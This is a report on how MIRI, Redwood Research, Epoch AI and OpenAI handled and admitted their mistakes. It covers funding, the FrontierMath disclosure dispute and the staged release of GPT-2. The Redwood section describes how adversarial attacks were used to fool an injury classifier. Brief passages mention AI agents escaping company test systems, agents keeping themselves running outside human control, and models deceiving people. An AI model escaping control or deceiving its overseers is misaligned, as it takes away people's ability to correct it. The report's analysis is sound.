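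Critics on LessWrong thought the delay was a serious error. In *robo's Shortform*, robo (2024) wrote that from 2013 to 2023 the people most worried about AI had researched how to build it in order to stop others from building dangerous AI. They had looked down on the more obvious method of asking governments to ban it, and were unprepared when the public turned out to be fairly receptive. The criticism is easier to make in hindsight, since MIRI credits ChatGPT with much of the change in public opinion, but MIRI could have tested the public's reaction earlier with little effort.

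Most of the comments on the strategy update were favorable. Several readers praised MIRI's humility, and one remarked that the decision must have been painful for people who had devoted their lives to a technical solution. A critic predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only discourage technical research.

One objection came from a MIRI staff member, and MIRI printed it as a note to the announcement. The staff member agreed with a short-term push on policy but thought MIRI's greater long-term strength was research. They wanted MIRI to employ more people on experiments and to develop technical standards that regulators could use. They also expected persuading AI companies and scientists to achieve more than appealing to the public. The note made clear that "we" in the announcement did not cover everyone at MIRI. Few organizations include an employee's disagreement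 in the announcement of a new strategy.

MIRI's new work has also produced a clearer admission of error than its research did. In the TIME article, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, which shocked many readers. A member of MIRI's communications staff later wrote in a forum comment that MIRI had not anticipated the reaction and would probably have worded the passage more clearly if it had. She was comfortable calling that a mistake and said she shared the blame because she had helped edit the draft. She could be that specific because the article had been widely read.

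### Money and staff after the admission

MIRI lost people in 2020 but still received about $6.4 million. In its December announcement, it reported $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on threats to humanity's future, and about $1.1 million from others. MIRI decided against a winter fundraiser because it already had this money and preferred to wait until its plans were more solid.

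| Year | Spending | Funding and reserves |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About $6 million | Sought $1 million, to reach 1.25 to 1.5 years of reserves |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy; no winter fundraiser |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | No fundraiser |
| 2024 | About $5.6 million (projected) | About $16 million in reserves |
| 2025 | About $7.1 million | About $10 million in reserves before donations from the December fundraiser |
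| 2026 | $8 million (median projection) | $12.9 million from two donors; reserves roughly tripled |

In December 2019 MIRI projected spending of about $6.8 million for 2020. A year later it raised the estimate to slightly more than $7.4 million, mainly because of staff relocation and precautions during the pandemic. The final figure in the table comes from *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, which lists 2020 as the peak year for its spending and team size. At the start of that year it expected to have 20 researchers. A forum user who looked into MIRI counted 11 people on its whole payroll at the end of 2022. Some of this decline resulted from the programme's failure and would have happened even if MIRI had not announced it.

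MIRI's revenue in 2021, the year after the admission, was apparently the highest in its history, at $25.6 million according to Longterm Wiki. MIRI has often received large gifts from people with cryptocurrency fortunes when prices were high, as they were in 2021, and those donors may have paid little attention to its research plans. The record revenue therefore does not show that donors rewarded MIRI's honesty, but the admission clearly did not ruin the organization. The support it received in 2020 and 2021 kept it from needing another fundraiser until December 2025.

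By then MIRI was asking donors to fund communication and policy, and it did not know how many of those who had supported its alignment research would also support the new work. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1.8 million from about 350 donors and another $1.6 million in matching funds, which together came to 57 percent of MIRI's $6 million goal. More than half of the donors were new, but returning donors gave 62 percent of the money, so many of MIRI's earlier supporters had accepted the change.

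An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Moskovitz's fortune, which is behind Open Philanthropy's grants, is now helping to pay for the replacement of research it had helped fund. One large gift is weak evidence of what donors in general think of MIRI's record. If MIRI spends $8 million a year, as it projected, it now has enough for about three years.

### A more visible programme

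MIRI now does most of its work in public. In their 2025 bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods. A year later, in a post with the same title, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed the year's events, including incidents in which AI agents escaped from company test systems, and considered the book in light of them. MIRI's leaders have not published a comparable review of the 2017 programme.

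In December 2025, MIRI had about seven full-time communications staff, and its governance team had drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. It still supported a small amount of technical alignment research. By early that month, MIRI was also publishing memos for policymakers. In one, it collected statements by Chinese officials to show that China was willing to negotiate over AI, and in another it warned that AI agents might soon be able to keep themselves running outside human control. In June 2026, MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a channel for news and analysis about AI.

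In November 2026 MIRI and the agency Don't Panic launched an advertising campaign against the race to build superintelligence, with a video intended for cinemas and outdoor advertising in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, LessWrong user rcc (2026) welcomed the spending on public communication but doubted that the video would persuade anyone new to the subject. The video did not define superintelligence or explain why it would threaten the things people love, and rcc thought viewers might confuse the term with the Trump administration's use of "Super Intelligence" for all AI. Another reader thought the video was fine because many people already distrusted AI companies.

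Neither of them had any figures, but both could watch the video and say what they thought of it, which nobody outside MIRI could do with its 2017 research. When MIRI launched its 2025 fundraiser, it said it still needed to hire someone to measure which arguments and kinds of communication were working.

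## Redwood Research and Epoch AI correct their own announcements

Redwood Research and Epoch AI each corrected a particular announcement that had given people the wrong impression. In 2022, Redwood admitted a disappointing result on a project whose data and trained models anyone could download. Outsiders could therefore check its account, which they could not do with MIRI's because MIRI kept its failed research private. In January 2025, Epoch AI admitted that it had not told many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for its mathematics test that OpenAI had funded it.

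### Training a story writer to avoid injuries

In August 2021, Redwood began a project, proposed by Paul Christiano, to test whether adversarial training could eliminate one kind of failure in an AI system. In adversarial training, people look for inputs that make a model fail, and developers then train the model on those inputs.

Redwood deliberately chose a simple task. A language model read three sentences of a story and was supposed to add one more without injuring any person or animal. Injuries included illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Redwood trained a second model, called a classifier, to estimate how likely each proposed sentence was to contain an injury. The language model kept proposing sentences until the classifier accepted one. Redwood's first goal was to make the classifier so reliable that nobody could find a three-sentence opening that had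 a noticeable chance of leading to an injury.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team started with 166,210 labeled passages based on fan fiction, then attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each one. Contractors first wrote passages by hand, trying to describe injuries the classifier would miss. This added 1,492 training examples. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased these to make another 12,514. Finally, contractors produced 4,904 rewrites with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected a passage's injury score and suggested replacements to lower it.

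For the final tests, Redwood set the classifier to reject any sentence with an injury score above about 0.2 percent. At that setting it also rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, but people who compared filtered and unfiltered stories liked them about equally.

| Test | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a contractor to find a missed injury, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
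| Average time without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in about 100,000 random passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Adversarial training made the classifier about twice as hard to fool deliberately but had no visible effect on its performance on ordinary stories. The test on random stories could hardly have shown an improvement, because the strict setting left the original classifier with only two misses.

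### "Too positive"

Redwood announced the results on LessWrong in May 2022. The post included most of the important numbers, such as the increase from 13 to 26 minutes. But Redwood described the work as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the risk of deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its developers' goals.

Some readers came away with too favorable an impression. One was impressed that Redwood had cut failures by three orders of magnitude. The failure rate had fallen from about 2.5 percent to 0.003 percent, but Redwood had achieved that with the original classifier at a strict setting, before any adversarial training. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked whether the project had worked. He had hoped for a method that would make it impossible for an unassisted person to fool the classifier, and did not think doubling the effort required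 was a substantial gain. A member of the team replied that he too had hoped for more, and that he wished the post had said more about this.

The correction came four months later, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). Daniel Ziegler, the paper's lead author, wrote on the team's behalf that the project "fell well short" of its goal, a system that never produced an injury as far as the team could tell. Adversarial training had neither lowered the rate of random failures nor eliminated the glaring ones. After the paper came out, Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, used the rewriting tool to look for a worse example and found one in about 40 minutes. In it, a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10 percent.

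Ziegler wrote that the first post's tone was "too positive" and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished. Redwood also put a note at the top of that post so new readers would see the correction before the claims.

He gave specific causes, most of them the team's own decisions. Redwood had told contractors to push the injury score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a remark implying that somebody's throat had been slit the day before. The team had updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final tools, which let them repeat the same tricks. The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the contractors' style. The task was also a poor model of the danger Redwood cared about, because a small classifier could miss an injury simply because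 it was not capable enough to interpret the sentence, whereas the worst catastrophes would require a very capable AI.

Because these choices could explain the weak results, Redwood did not think the project had shown that the method fails. It still called adversarial training one of the most promising approaches to preventing rare catastrophic failures, and planned to study it on simpler tasks. That was a reasonable reading of one badly designed test, but it also meant that the result could only be weak evidence against the method. An outside critique the following spring said that adversarial training was an early focus for Redwood and that the group had changed its research agenda several times.

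The numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The classifier had 304 million parameters, which was small even then. A reader soon showed that GPT-3 could identify the injury in the exploding-eyes passage if asked to go through it step by step. Redwood answered that this was unsurprising, since Thomas had designed the passage to fool a different model. It said the important question was how easily someone could find a failure in whichever model they attacked.

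### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to test AI models. More than 60 mathematicians helped write them, and a typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve. Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that AI companies could not train models on them.

Epoch announced FrontierMath on November 7, 2024, without mentioning OpenAI. On December 20, OpenAI introduced its o3 model and said it had solved 25 percent of the problems, when the previous best was 2 percent. The same day, Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", but did not say that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

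A LessWrong user called meemi brought this to wider attention in January 2025, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The post said that many contributors had not known about the funding, even though Epoch had asked them to take strict security precautions, such as not discussing the problems by email. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that, according to the post, most contributors had believed only Epoch would use their work.

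Access to the problems could help OpenAI even if it never trained a model on them, because it could test many versions of a model whenever it liked and keep the changes that raised the score. Some contributors were worried about AI risk and might not have wanted to help an AI company in this way. One mathematician who had worked on FrontierMath said that an industry sponsor had been obvious from the beginning and that OpenAI was the natural guess. He had drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it.

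### Two accounts of one contract

On January 19, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied under meemi's post: "We made a mistake in not being more transparent about OpenAI's involvement." Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, and it had never named the lab. Besiroglu said the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing its funding source or OpenAI's access to the data. He said Epoch should have refused to sign unless it could tell its contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

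A few days later Epoch AI published a formal statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, explaining that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's model on them and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before the launch of o3.

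In the statement, Epoch acknowledged that the contract had never prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. This is consistent with Besiroglu's account if the contract only forbade naming OpenAI, but it removes much of Epoch's excuse, because mathematicians who objected to working for any AI company could have declined without knowing which one it was. Epoch conceded that it should have informed contributors more systematically, but did not explain why it hadn't.

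Epoch also corrected Besiroglu's description of the holdout set, the problems it held back to check OpenAI's results independently. He had written as if the set already existed and OpenAI had not seen it. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote on Reddit that the set was still in development and that Epoch had not yet verified o3's score, although he personally believed it. In the statement, Epoch said it was finalizing 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

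Epoch left out the verbal agreement about training, which had worried readers most, and did not say how much OpenAI had paid. One reader had already urged Epoch to get the agreement in writing and offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 at all. If that was true, meemi wrote, it had been wrong to spread a rumor that OpenAI used the problems to check its models during development.

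### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to publish the same information with each benchmark. The post *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* thanked Epoch for accepting the criticism, but called for written agreements covering every use of a benchmark, including tests during development. meemi thought Epoch was understating the problem by calling it unclear communication, because Epoch had advertised FrontierMath as free of concerns about leaked answers. When readers asked about Epoch's next benchmark, an employee guessed that it would stay private but declined to commit the organization to that.

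Epoch's later disclosures are much better. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026) specifies what OpenAI could see and gives separate scores for the problems whose solutions OpenAI could not see. FrontierMath's easier problems are in Tiers 1 to 3 and the hardest are in Tier 4.

| | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 290 | 48 |
| Solutions OpenAI had | 237 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score on problems outside the holdout set | 52% | 25% |
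| GPT-5.4 Pro's score on the holdout set | 42% | 55% |

If OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions it held, we would expect higher scores outside the holdout set in both columns. In Tier 4 the model instead scored higher on the holdout set, and neither difference is statistically significant. These results suggest there was no blatant cheating, but the holdout sets are too small to rule out a modest advantage.

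These separate scores took a while to appear. In the 2025 discussion *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a reader complained that results for the problems withheld from OpenAI did not seem to be public. Epoch has since also changed how it presents its funders, naming Schmidt Sciences in the first line of *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a newer collection of unsolved problems. Epoch charges for access to the programs that check the answers, but has committed to offering access on equal terms and giving nobody exclusive rights.

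### Which corrections readers could test

Epoch's admission was clearly prompted by meemi's post. Epoch had a month after the launch of o3 to explain OpenAI's access, but did so only when the post drew attention to it. It is less clear whether Redwood's admission was prompted. Habryka had publicly pointed out the main weakness, and he and Holden Karnofsky later gave detailed feedback on the retrospective. But Redwood was under little pressure by September, and the most embarrassing example in the retrospective came from its chief executive.

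The correction does not seem to have hurt Redwood. Habryka later praised the post for not "trying to always frame one's research in a positive light", and said that Redwood had not made a similar error since. The dispute affected Epoch for longer. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of AI and mathematics, still called o3's result "somewhat controversial" because of the funding and access. That damage probably came from the secrecy, not the apology. OpenAI had commissioned harder problems from Epoch before the statement, and Epoch received its largest grant from Coefficient Giving in 2026.

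Readers could check much more of what Redwood said. Redwood published its adversarial examples and its classifier, so anyone could run the exploding-eyes passage through the model. The published figures also show that the retrospective exaggerated slightly when it said the rewriting tool made contractors twice as fast. By the averages in the paper, the tool made them about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

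Outsiders could compare the dated versions of Epoch's FrontierMath paper, and meemi did so to establish when the acknowledgment of OpenAI appeared. They could not read the contract, and Epoch has released only twelve of the problems because publishing the rest would ruin the test. Readers therefore have to trust Epoch's account of the holdout scores.

They also had to trust Epoch about the quality of the problems, and its first estimate of the error rate was far too low. When it released FrontierMath, Epoch estimated that 7 percent of the problems contained errors, and it repeated that figure in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026 it disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the benchmark, according to its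 *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch volunteered these figures but did not explain in either notice why its original estimate was so low.

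## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, and how the company later described it

OpenAI reinterpreted one of its best-known safety decisions six years after making it, whereas Redwood Research and Epoch AI corrected their announcements within a few months. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It then published the model in steps over nine months. In March 2025, it cited the episode as an example of "outsized caution", and Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, accused it of rewriting history.

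### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. By doing this repeatedly, the model could continue almost any passage a user gave it. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it set records on several standard language modeling tests without training on the tests' own material. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, it produced reasonable text in about half of its attempts. It also sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

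OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse. It therefore published only a much smaller version, along with a paper and the code for generating text, and withheld the larger models, the training data, and the training code. OpenAI had predicted in its charter nearly a year earlier that safety concerns would lead it to publish less of its research, and it thought GPT-2 might be an early case.

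OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss the strategy publicly in six months. Calling it an experiment makes it harder to judge later whether the decision was a mistake, because an experiment can be worth running even if it turns out to have been unnecessary.

### Four sizes in nine months

In May 2019 OpenAI announced that it would use staged release for GPT-2, publishing smaller versions of the model before larger ones and leaving time between them to look for misuse. It would also share the larger versions privately with selected researchers.

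| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 | Also published |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No score | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Sample outputs from all four sizes; a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | First version of a report; a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | Updated report; a better detector |

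(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

In its February announcement, OpenAI did not say that it would ever release the larger models. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) treated the May plan as a revision of OpenAI's stance. But in November OpenAI referred to its "original staged release plan", and its full report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), presents staged release as what the company chose instead of publishing everything in February. OpenAI may have had such a plan from the start, but if so, it didn't tell the public. Long before 2025, then, the company had begun to make the history of GPT-2 sound more orderly than it was.

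The reasons for waiting also changed. In May, OpenAI judged that many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355-million-parameter version. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Other developers released larger language models that autumn, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give developers "a test case of a full staged release process". By then the delay could have done little to keep the technology from anyone, and its main purpose was to demonstrate the release process.

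### The evidence for releasing everything

The credibility scores came from a survey by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, OpenAI's partners at Cornell University. The scores combined readers' ratings of how clear, accurate and believable the generated news stories were. Increasing the model's size from 355 million to 774 million parameters raised the score by 0.65 points, but increasing it further to 1.5 billion added only 0.19. OpenAI said the small second gain made it more inclined to release the largest model.

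The scores are a reasonable argument for the last step, since the 774-million-parameter version was already public. They support the earlier steps less well. Many readers noticed errors in the stories and explained them away, and in August OpenAI had said that an earlier Cornell study made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models. Solaiman and colleagues also noted that the largest model's advantage lay mainly in its best outputs, not its average output. A propagandist who generates 20 articles and publishes the best one would therefore gain more from the largest model than the average score suggests.

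The same report corrected the August version's finding that the 774-million-parameter model sometimes outperformed the 1.5-billion-parameter one. After further work by the Cornell researchers, the report concluded that the larger model was generally better. The correction is only a footnote, but it includes the earlier claim and the reason for the change.

OpenAI's new detector identified text from the full model with about 95 percent accuracy, which OpenAI did not consider good enough for the detector to be used alone. For example, if 100 of 10,000 posts on a website were machine-written and the detector classified 95 percent of each kind correctly, it would catch 95 of the machine-written posts but also flag 495 written by people. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. The detector was also worse at short texts, which are common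 on social media, and publishing it could help people learn to evade it.

Another partner, a center on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, tested how GPT-2 could be deliberately misused. Its researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on material from white supremacists, Marxists, jihadist Islamists and anarchists. The fine-tuned models wrote propaganda that was fairly consistent with each ideology. Their text was also much harder for an existing detector to recognize, but the detector still flagged a small share of it and produced almost no false positives. Investigators could therefore reasonably suspect an account even if only one or two percent of its posts were flagged.

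OpenAI's remaining argument for release was that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Its staff had monitored public forums, including ones where people organized disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but almost no plans to do so, and no sign that anyone was writing the necessary software. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that threats from less skilled attackers were "not as immediate as we previously thought". This revision of its forecast was the closest OpenAI came in 2019 to admitting an error, and it did not extend to the decision to withhold the model.

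The search could not cover the most capable attackers. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals are hard to observe, and mentioned that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. It is also hard to judge the original decision from the results, because the public had only the smaller models until November. Nine months without visible misuse showed that those models were fairly safe to publish, but not what would have happened if OpenAI had published the full model in February, before anyone had built detectors.

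### Hype, obstruction and easy copying

Many academic researchers immediately objected to OpenAI's announcement. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that specialists in language technology had reacted mostly negatively. They argued that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. Packt Hub collected critics' tweets, some of them angry. Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science, and called its conduct the "opposite of open". Mark Riedl thought the work was good, but pointed out that withholding the model made it seem more impressive while preventing anyone from checking it.

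OpenAI had helped reporters cover the story by letting a few news outlets try a demonstration version, according to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. OpenAI's own monitoring later supported part of the complaint about hype, since Solaiman and colleagues attributed the early talk of misuse to the media coverage and found that this talk had declined by mid-May. None of this shows that the fears were insincere, but publicizing a danger to start a debate also alerts people who might exploit it. OpenAI did not discuss whether a quieter announcement would have been safer.

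According to VentureBeat, early critics said that OpenAI's failure to release its code threatened scientists who lacked the resources to replicate the model. OpenAI responded by sharing the larger models with four research institutions and publishing about 250,000 sample outputs from each model size. The sharing agreement required partners to show OpenAI each manuscript 30 days before submitting it and to get approval before publishing, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. It limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that each agreement took extensive negotiation and that private sharing could disadvantage researchers with less computing power.

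Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for recognizing their own output. OpenAI's experiments partly contradict him. Its best detector was based on RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, and it beat a GPT-2 detector of the same size. Researchers could also train detectors on the published samples without having the model. However, they could not fine-tune the larger versions, and fine-tuning was one of the best ways to evade detection.

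Some people defended at least part of the decision. An article in The Gradient, a magazine about AI, argued that AI research could continue sustainably only if developers considered how people might misuse what they released. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belonged, called the staged release a useful experiment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it had achieved little because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had copied the approach for its own model, Grover, liked the process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

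### Students who could copy the model

OpenAI expected people to replicate GPT-2. In February it wrote that withholding the model would limit how many organizations could do so at first and give everyone more time to discuss the consequences. We can check this claim against what students at two universities did.

Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, replicated GPT-2 and announced plans to publish his version. In June 2019, after talking with other researchers, he decided against it and explained why in an essay called "The Hacker Learns to Trust". In August, Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan at Brown published a model similar to GPT-2, partly to show that it could be done.

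Leahy's decision supports OpenAI's hope that discussion would make developers more careful. He had no contract with OpenAI and gave up the recognition that publishing could have brought him. But a single replication could defeat the purpose of withholding the model, and OpenAI had no way to stop the Brown students. In OpenAI's report, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy once the company had described the model and released smaller versions. They also admitted that before the announcement OpenAI had not known how soon other laboratories might publish something similar, and that it was mostly unable to find out how far the replication efforts had got.

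The replications therefore suggest that OpenAI gained a few months at most. It could have learned this sooner by asking other labs. However, researchers usually keep unpublished work private, and OpenAI would have had to reveal its own.

### "Outsized caution"

OpenAI discussed the GPT-2 release again in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company explained that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that case, developers would have little chance to learn from weaker systems, and could only practice for the leap by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI said it had done this with GPT-2.

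OpenAI now expected a long series of gradually more useful systems. In OpenAI's view, the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and apply what it learns from how people use and misuse it, an approach it calls iterative deployment. It concluded that in a world of continuous progress "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

OpenAI seems to have revised the passage soon after publishing it. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quoted a version in which the caution was "disproportionate" and OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2. The current text has "outsized" and "initially didn't release". The second change corrects an inaccuracy, since OpenAI eventually released the whole model. The company added no note about the revision.

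By the test used for the other cases, OpenAI described a policy reversal and only implied a mistake. It named a past decision and a belief behind it that it no longer held, but it did not say that it should have released GPT-2 in February 2019, that the delay had harmed anyone, or that it owed its critics an apology. Nolan read the passage as conceding that some of those critics had been right.

The mistake it implied was also convenient for OpenAI. Most of the admissions by GiveWell and 80,000 Hours made those organizations look less competent or less honest, and gave donors a reason to leave. A company that sells access to AI models loses little by saying it was once too slow to release one. It may even gain some freedom, because it can cite GPT-2 when anyone asks it to delay the next model.

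### Brundage's objection and the 2019 documents

Brundage had left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish. He helped write the February 2019 announcement, the May update and the full report, so he knew the decision well and had his own work to defend.

He praised most of the 2025 document but objected to the passage on GPT-2. In posts quoted by Nolan, he wrote that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that this approach was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He asked what part of the decision had depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous, and answered, "None of it." OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

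What OpenAI published in 2019 gives its account some support. The staged release was clearly in part practice for handling later models. OpenAI presented the decision as a case study for the field and expected safety concerns to grow. In August its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that a field hoping to build AGI would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating them. In November OpenAI kept to its release schedule for the benefit of "developers of future powerful models", although the schedule no longer had much protective value.

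But people also rehearse for dangers they expect to grow slowly, so a rehearsal does not imply a belief in sudden leaps. OpenAI wrote in August 2019 that the problems with large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time". Solaiman and colleagues described performance as tending to improve with size, and they wanted to use findings from smaller models to decide what to do with larger ones. That method would make little sense if the next model might be completely different from the last, and it is very close to what OpenAI later called iterative deployment.

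OpenAI also said in the 2019 documents that it was worried about GPT-2 itself, for specific reasons such as fake news and phishing. It mentioned malicious uses again in 2025, but by calling the caution outsized, it made the decision sound like practice on a harmless model. Staff may have privately expected a sudden leap without writing it down, but Brundage would probably have known, and OpenAI has offered no evidence for its version.

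Brundage is closer to the record on the disputed point, but his account oversimplifies in one respect. In February, OpenAI withheld the larger models and promised a discussion. It did not announce a staged release until May. The later steps resemble iterative deployment much more than the February decision does. OpenAI's approach in 2019, holding back a finished model while studying its smaller versions, also differs from releasing each new model to learn from its use.

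Clark, who later joined Anthropic, has given a more useful account of what went wrong. In a 2024 essay quoted by Willison (2024), he wrote that his and others' forecasts would come true at some point, but that "we have a poor record" of predicting when, on what scale and how severely. He considered this a big problem when people use imagined future risks to justify present policies. Clark's explanation fits the 2019 evidence better than OpenAI's. Solaiman and colleagues had already found that some threats were less immediate than expected, and that mistake about timing can be explained without a theory of how AGI will arrive.

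### When a precaution is followed by no visible harm

Brundage worried more about how OpenAI might use the history than about the history itself. He thought the passage set up a burden of proof under which concerns are treated as alarmist and a company needs "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to act on them. Without that evidence, it would "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

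If a company takes a precaution and nothing bad happens, the danger may have been small, the precaution may have worked, or harm may have gone unnoticed. For GPT-2, the first explanation is the most likely. Replications appeared within months, OpenAI eventually released the full model, and neither critics nor defenders now point to any disaster that followed. The nine-month staged release may have helped a little by giving researchers time to build detectors, but it would be hard to argue that it prevented a catastrophe.

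Even so, the outcome does not settle whether the precaution was reasonable in February 2019, when nobody knew what people would do with such a model. OpenAI could end a delay at any time, but once it had released the model's weights (its trained parameters), it could not have withdrawn them if the fears had proved correct. thezvi similarly argues that the concerns look silly only in hindsight, and that the purpose of gradual release is to test such fears while it is still possible to stop. In his view, iterative deployment is a good policy only if a company uses it partly to find out when to stop.

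The critics of 2019 had a fair point that delay also does harm. Researchers lost months of access to the model, and if every plausible fear justified withholding a model, companies could keep their work from outside inspection indefinitely. Repeated false alarms might also make people less willing to listen to a real one. So a developer that withholds a model should at least say what it is afraid of, what evidence would change its mind and when it will decide. OpenAI explained its fears well and made some progress on the other two by listing the factors behind its May decision and reporting again in August and November.

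Brundage's interpretation is harsher than the 2025 document as a whole. OpenAI also wrote there that it would start to reduce risks before they fully materialized, and that it might restrict a dangerous model to trusted users or release only tools developed with it. Those passages do not require overwhelming evidence. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, nevertheless thought OpenAI seemed to be preparing justifications for departing from its earlier safety standards. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases new versions often, with small changes each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would change so little from one to the next.

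About a month later, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. These were among the harms OpenAI had feared from GPT-2. The change does not prove that Brundage was right about OpenAI's motives, but the GPT-2 story would be a helpful precedent for such a decision.

Staged release remained in use after GPT-2. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some experts still recommended it, but also describes how easily it can fail. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights, and someone leaked them 12 days later. In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns and to have access approved customer by customer, according to *The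 US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). In October 2026, Dario Amodei, who also co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, said Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months, as reported in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's recent practice also requires more justification for release than its 2025 passage about GPT-2 suggests. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. It based this on tests of the model's capabilities rather than waiting for someone to use it in an attack. In 2019 it had no comparable threshold for GPT-2 and had to rely on broad fears and what it could find in online forums.

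The assumption of gradual progress is still disputed, including by some people who build the models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to deceive them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working. If that is right, a company could release a long series of models without serious harm and learn very little about whether the next one is safe.

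## OpenAI changes its mind about openness, twice

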